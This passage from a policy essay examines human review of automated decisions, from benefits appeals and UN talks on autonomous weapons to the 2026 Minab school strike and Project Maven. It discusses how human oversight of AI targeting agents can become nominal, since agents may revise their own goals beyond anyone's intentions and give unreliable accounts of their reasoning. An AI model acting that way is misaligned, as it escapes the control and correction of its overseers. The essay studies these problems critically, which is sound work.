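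Green objects that a right to later review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many do not know about the right or cannot afford to use it, and a remedy may come too late. Both scandals support his objection. Australian tribunal members repeatedly found the same error but could correct only the case in front of them. Dutch judges could have rejected the rule itself but for years did not.

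Still, appeals have an advantage over checking every file, because people with evidence against the program's decision, such as wage slips, have more reason to complain. The earlier reviewer, who catches 40% of errors and overturns 4% of correct results, did more harm than good when only 5% of the program's decisions were wrong. If people appeal mainly when they have a good case, so that 30% of the decisions she sees are wrong, she corrects 12 in every 100 and wrongly overturns about three.

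That doesn't help a family that never appeals, but an office can treat each successful appeal as evidence about other files. Once the mother has shown that her employer entered a month's wages twice, someone at the office should check the files of everyone else who works there for the same error and restore any payments stopped because of it. The Australian department had this kind of evidence from the tribunal and full authority to act on it.

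## Targeting decisions and the demand for meaningful human control

People who want human control over weapons want it before the strike, because a strike cannot be appealed and put right afterwards the way a benefits decision can. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It started from two cases that it expected nearly everyone to reject: a machine that uses force with no human control at all, and a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to fire, without knowing what he is firing at. The word "meaningful" excludes both, and Article 36 left states to work out what else it required.

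### The UN talks, 2013 to 2026

The same year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Their users probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a 2026 briefing by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

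The convention now has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2019 they accepted that humans must remain responsible for using these weapons. Two years later they did little more than reaffirm this, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

By early 2026, the experts' draft included the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. The expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the report no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the predictability and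 reliability of weapons.

This wording treats human control as a means of complying with the law. If a weapon complied with the law better without supervision, that reason for control would disappear. Anyone who thinks machines should not decide to kill people, however accurate they are, needs an ethical reason, and the report has dropped its reference to ethics.

In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference in November could not agree to negotiate. Instead, it gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts may recommend that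 the accord be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but no state has promised to accept such a recommendation. At the end of 2026, there is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

### Control, judgement and involvement

Someone has control over a weapon if she can direct and stop it, and she exercises judgement if she works out whether an attack is right and lawful. A pilot who steers a bomb precisely onto the wrong house has control but has judged badly. A submarine captain who fires a homing torpedo may have judged well, even though he can't call it back.

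The United States has long preferred to speak of judgement. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer could meet this requirement by deciding carefully where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Britain has asked for "context-appropriate human involvement", an even weaker standard. Under its 2022 policy, involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or just setting its limits beforehand.

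States that use the term "human control" may want different things. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a September debate in which Austria said that humans must always remain in control and asked for a treaty. Russia also called human control important but opposed new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Italy said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If setting a weapon's limits months in advance counts as indirect control, nearly every weapon is under human control.

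### Why a person should decide to kill

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that delegating the decision to kill to machines would dehumanise war further, because it removes a moment of deliberation when someone might choose not to kill. Susienka makes a similar argument about judges. On this view, a person killed because sensor readings matched a profile also suffers an indignity, even if he was a lawful target.

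Yet a gunner who shells a map reference doesn't consider anyone in particular either. The dignity argument therefore either counts against much of ordinary warfare or applies only where somebody could have considered the person and didn't. The second version is more plausible, and would cover a soldier trying to surrender to a machine that doesn't recognise the gesture. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions surrendering soldiers, but the main reason it gives for the ban is that such weapons would risk breaking existing law.

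The second argument concerns responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users must understand how a weapon functions. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion from his thought experiment about a bomber. Human control makes it easier to identify who should be held accountable, but it doesn't ensure that they will be, as a 2026 strike on an Iranian school has shown.

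The third argument is that people hold back. A soldier may refuse an order or hesitate at the sight of a child. Governments may also go to war more readily if they can send machines. But soldiers also kill out of panic and revenge. A commander may value a machine's obedience because some of his troops would refuse an unlawful order. The argument is therefore stronger against governments that mean to commit crimes than against those trying to avoid them.

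### Whether accurate weapons would spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. A machine has no fear for its life, so it can hold fire until the target is clearly identified, and it has no desire for revenge. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards the ship. If a more automated ship would have held its fire, those 290 people died because the decision was left to humans. Defenders of human control have to say how many such deaths they would accept, just as defenders of human review have to accept some wrong decisions about benefits.

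The evidence that AI has spared civilians is poor. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into targeting, had done so. The rise in deaths doesn't show that AI was the cause, because the wars also changed. In one of his cases, a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and a third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If Shabibi's account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly but could not identify the people inside.

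A lower error rate may not save lives if the number of strikes rises. Suppose analysts approve 100 targets a day and get 5% wrong, causing five mistaken strikes. If they approve 1,000 with AI and get 2% wrong, they cause 20. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible, which leaves operators very little time to review each one.

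Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Without those checks, nobody can know whether the error rate in Iran was closer to 2% or 5%.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media give a total of 182. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted playground markings by 2018.

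A preliminary US military inquiry held the United States responsible, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). In April, investigators sent findings to US Central Command, which ran the operation. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. The Pentagon had still published nothing when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. A UN-backed mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

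Accounts of how it happened rest largely on unnamed officials. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises what they alleged:

- The main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to it.
- Staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
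- Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why.
- Central Command had cut its civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. It has reportedly since changed the software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. That change doesn't show that the old version malfunctioned, since a company may add a feature it had no obligation to provide.

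Other sources put more of the blame on people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who say human analysts built the target list and missed public information about the school, which AI might have found with a simple search. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

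In all these accounts, people supplied the false classification, but the accounts differ over what happened next. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff over-relied on Maven, as Skitka's students did on their cockpit aid, and took the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. If CNN's sources are right, a system did warn people and they went ahead anyway, so they were hardly deferring to it. Both may be true of different people. Either way, whoever shortened the time for checking and removed the checkers resembles the managers of the rushed benefits officer. Nobody has shown that a computer decided to strike Minab, whereas Anders's officials supposedly let one overrule MacArthur.

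Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress asked what part AI had played in choosing the target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while it was investigating. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision, which may well be true but leaves open how much the human had left to decide.

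### When AI interprets the intelligence

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that very little human judgment may remain in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. She focuses on agents built on language models that would combine reports from drones, intercepted messages and patrols into one picture of the battlefield. She says it is unclear how far armies already use such agents for this, but the Pentagon promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in its January 2026 strategy.

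In her example, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. Three cameras have picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes, and the agent uses this to give a probable answer. Older software could pursue only preprogrammed goals, but this agent decides what the order means, which sensors to consult, which reports to rely on and when to ask a human. It also stores information from earlier missions, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the people watching.

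Davidovic sets a modest minimum: human judgement must be an important part of the explanation for a strike. An army's choice of one building over another usually depends on how someone interpreted the intelligence. If an AI agent interpreted it, the agent's work explains the strike, and the human approval at the end explains little.

She compares the person who approves with a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was nearby and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. To understand the mistake, we would look at what the officer left out rather than at the prosecutor's signature.

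A similar mistake may already have occurred. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, CNN reported that AI-produced intelligence led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error was discovered only after US forces had moved to make the ship submit to inspection. An officer who approved that move might have judged sensibly from the information she had.

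However, commanders have always depended on what their staff chose to show them. The prosecutor's mistake involved no machine, and in Minab people made the false classification. Whoever approved that strike may have had as little to judge as anyone in Davidovic's examples. But investigators can question an analyst about what he left out and why, while an agent's account of its own reasons may be unreliable. The prosecutor could also have asked whether there was any evidence in the suspect's favour. An army could require its agents to show what they discarded, though that helps only if the person approving has time to read it.

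Davidovic considers the reply that people exercise enough judgement when they design and test a system. She accepts that humans need not decide at every step. But an agent that breaks an order into goals of its own and revises them as it learns may depart so far from anyone's intentions that neither the developers nor the commander can explain the result. She thinks live human supervision would be too slow, and supervision by a second agent would leave people judging the supervisor rather than the target. She regards a ban as unrealistic and recommends better testing and fixed limits that no language model interprets. She also warns against treating a final signature as a safeguard.

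Whether the designer could predict what the system would do matters more than the distance between designer and strike. If realistic tests showed that an agent nearly always understood orders as commanders meant them, the designers' judgement would explain much of what the agent did. The Red Cross working paper calls testing and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. States that want judgement in design to count as human control therefore need the requirements on predictability and reliability that the September report left out.

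Advance judgement works best when the facts don't change. A ship's crew can't approve every shot at incoming missiles, but they can decide when to switch on an automatic gun, and an incoming missile remains a missile. The Red Cross would restrict autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks and radars for a similar reason, since a bus that carried soldiers yesterday may be full of civilians today. The site in Minab had changed in the same way. Tests might have taught staff not to rely on Maven to flag old intelligence, but a person or a machine had to look at the site again to find that the base now had a school beside it.
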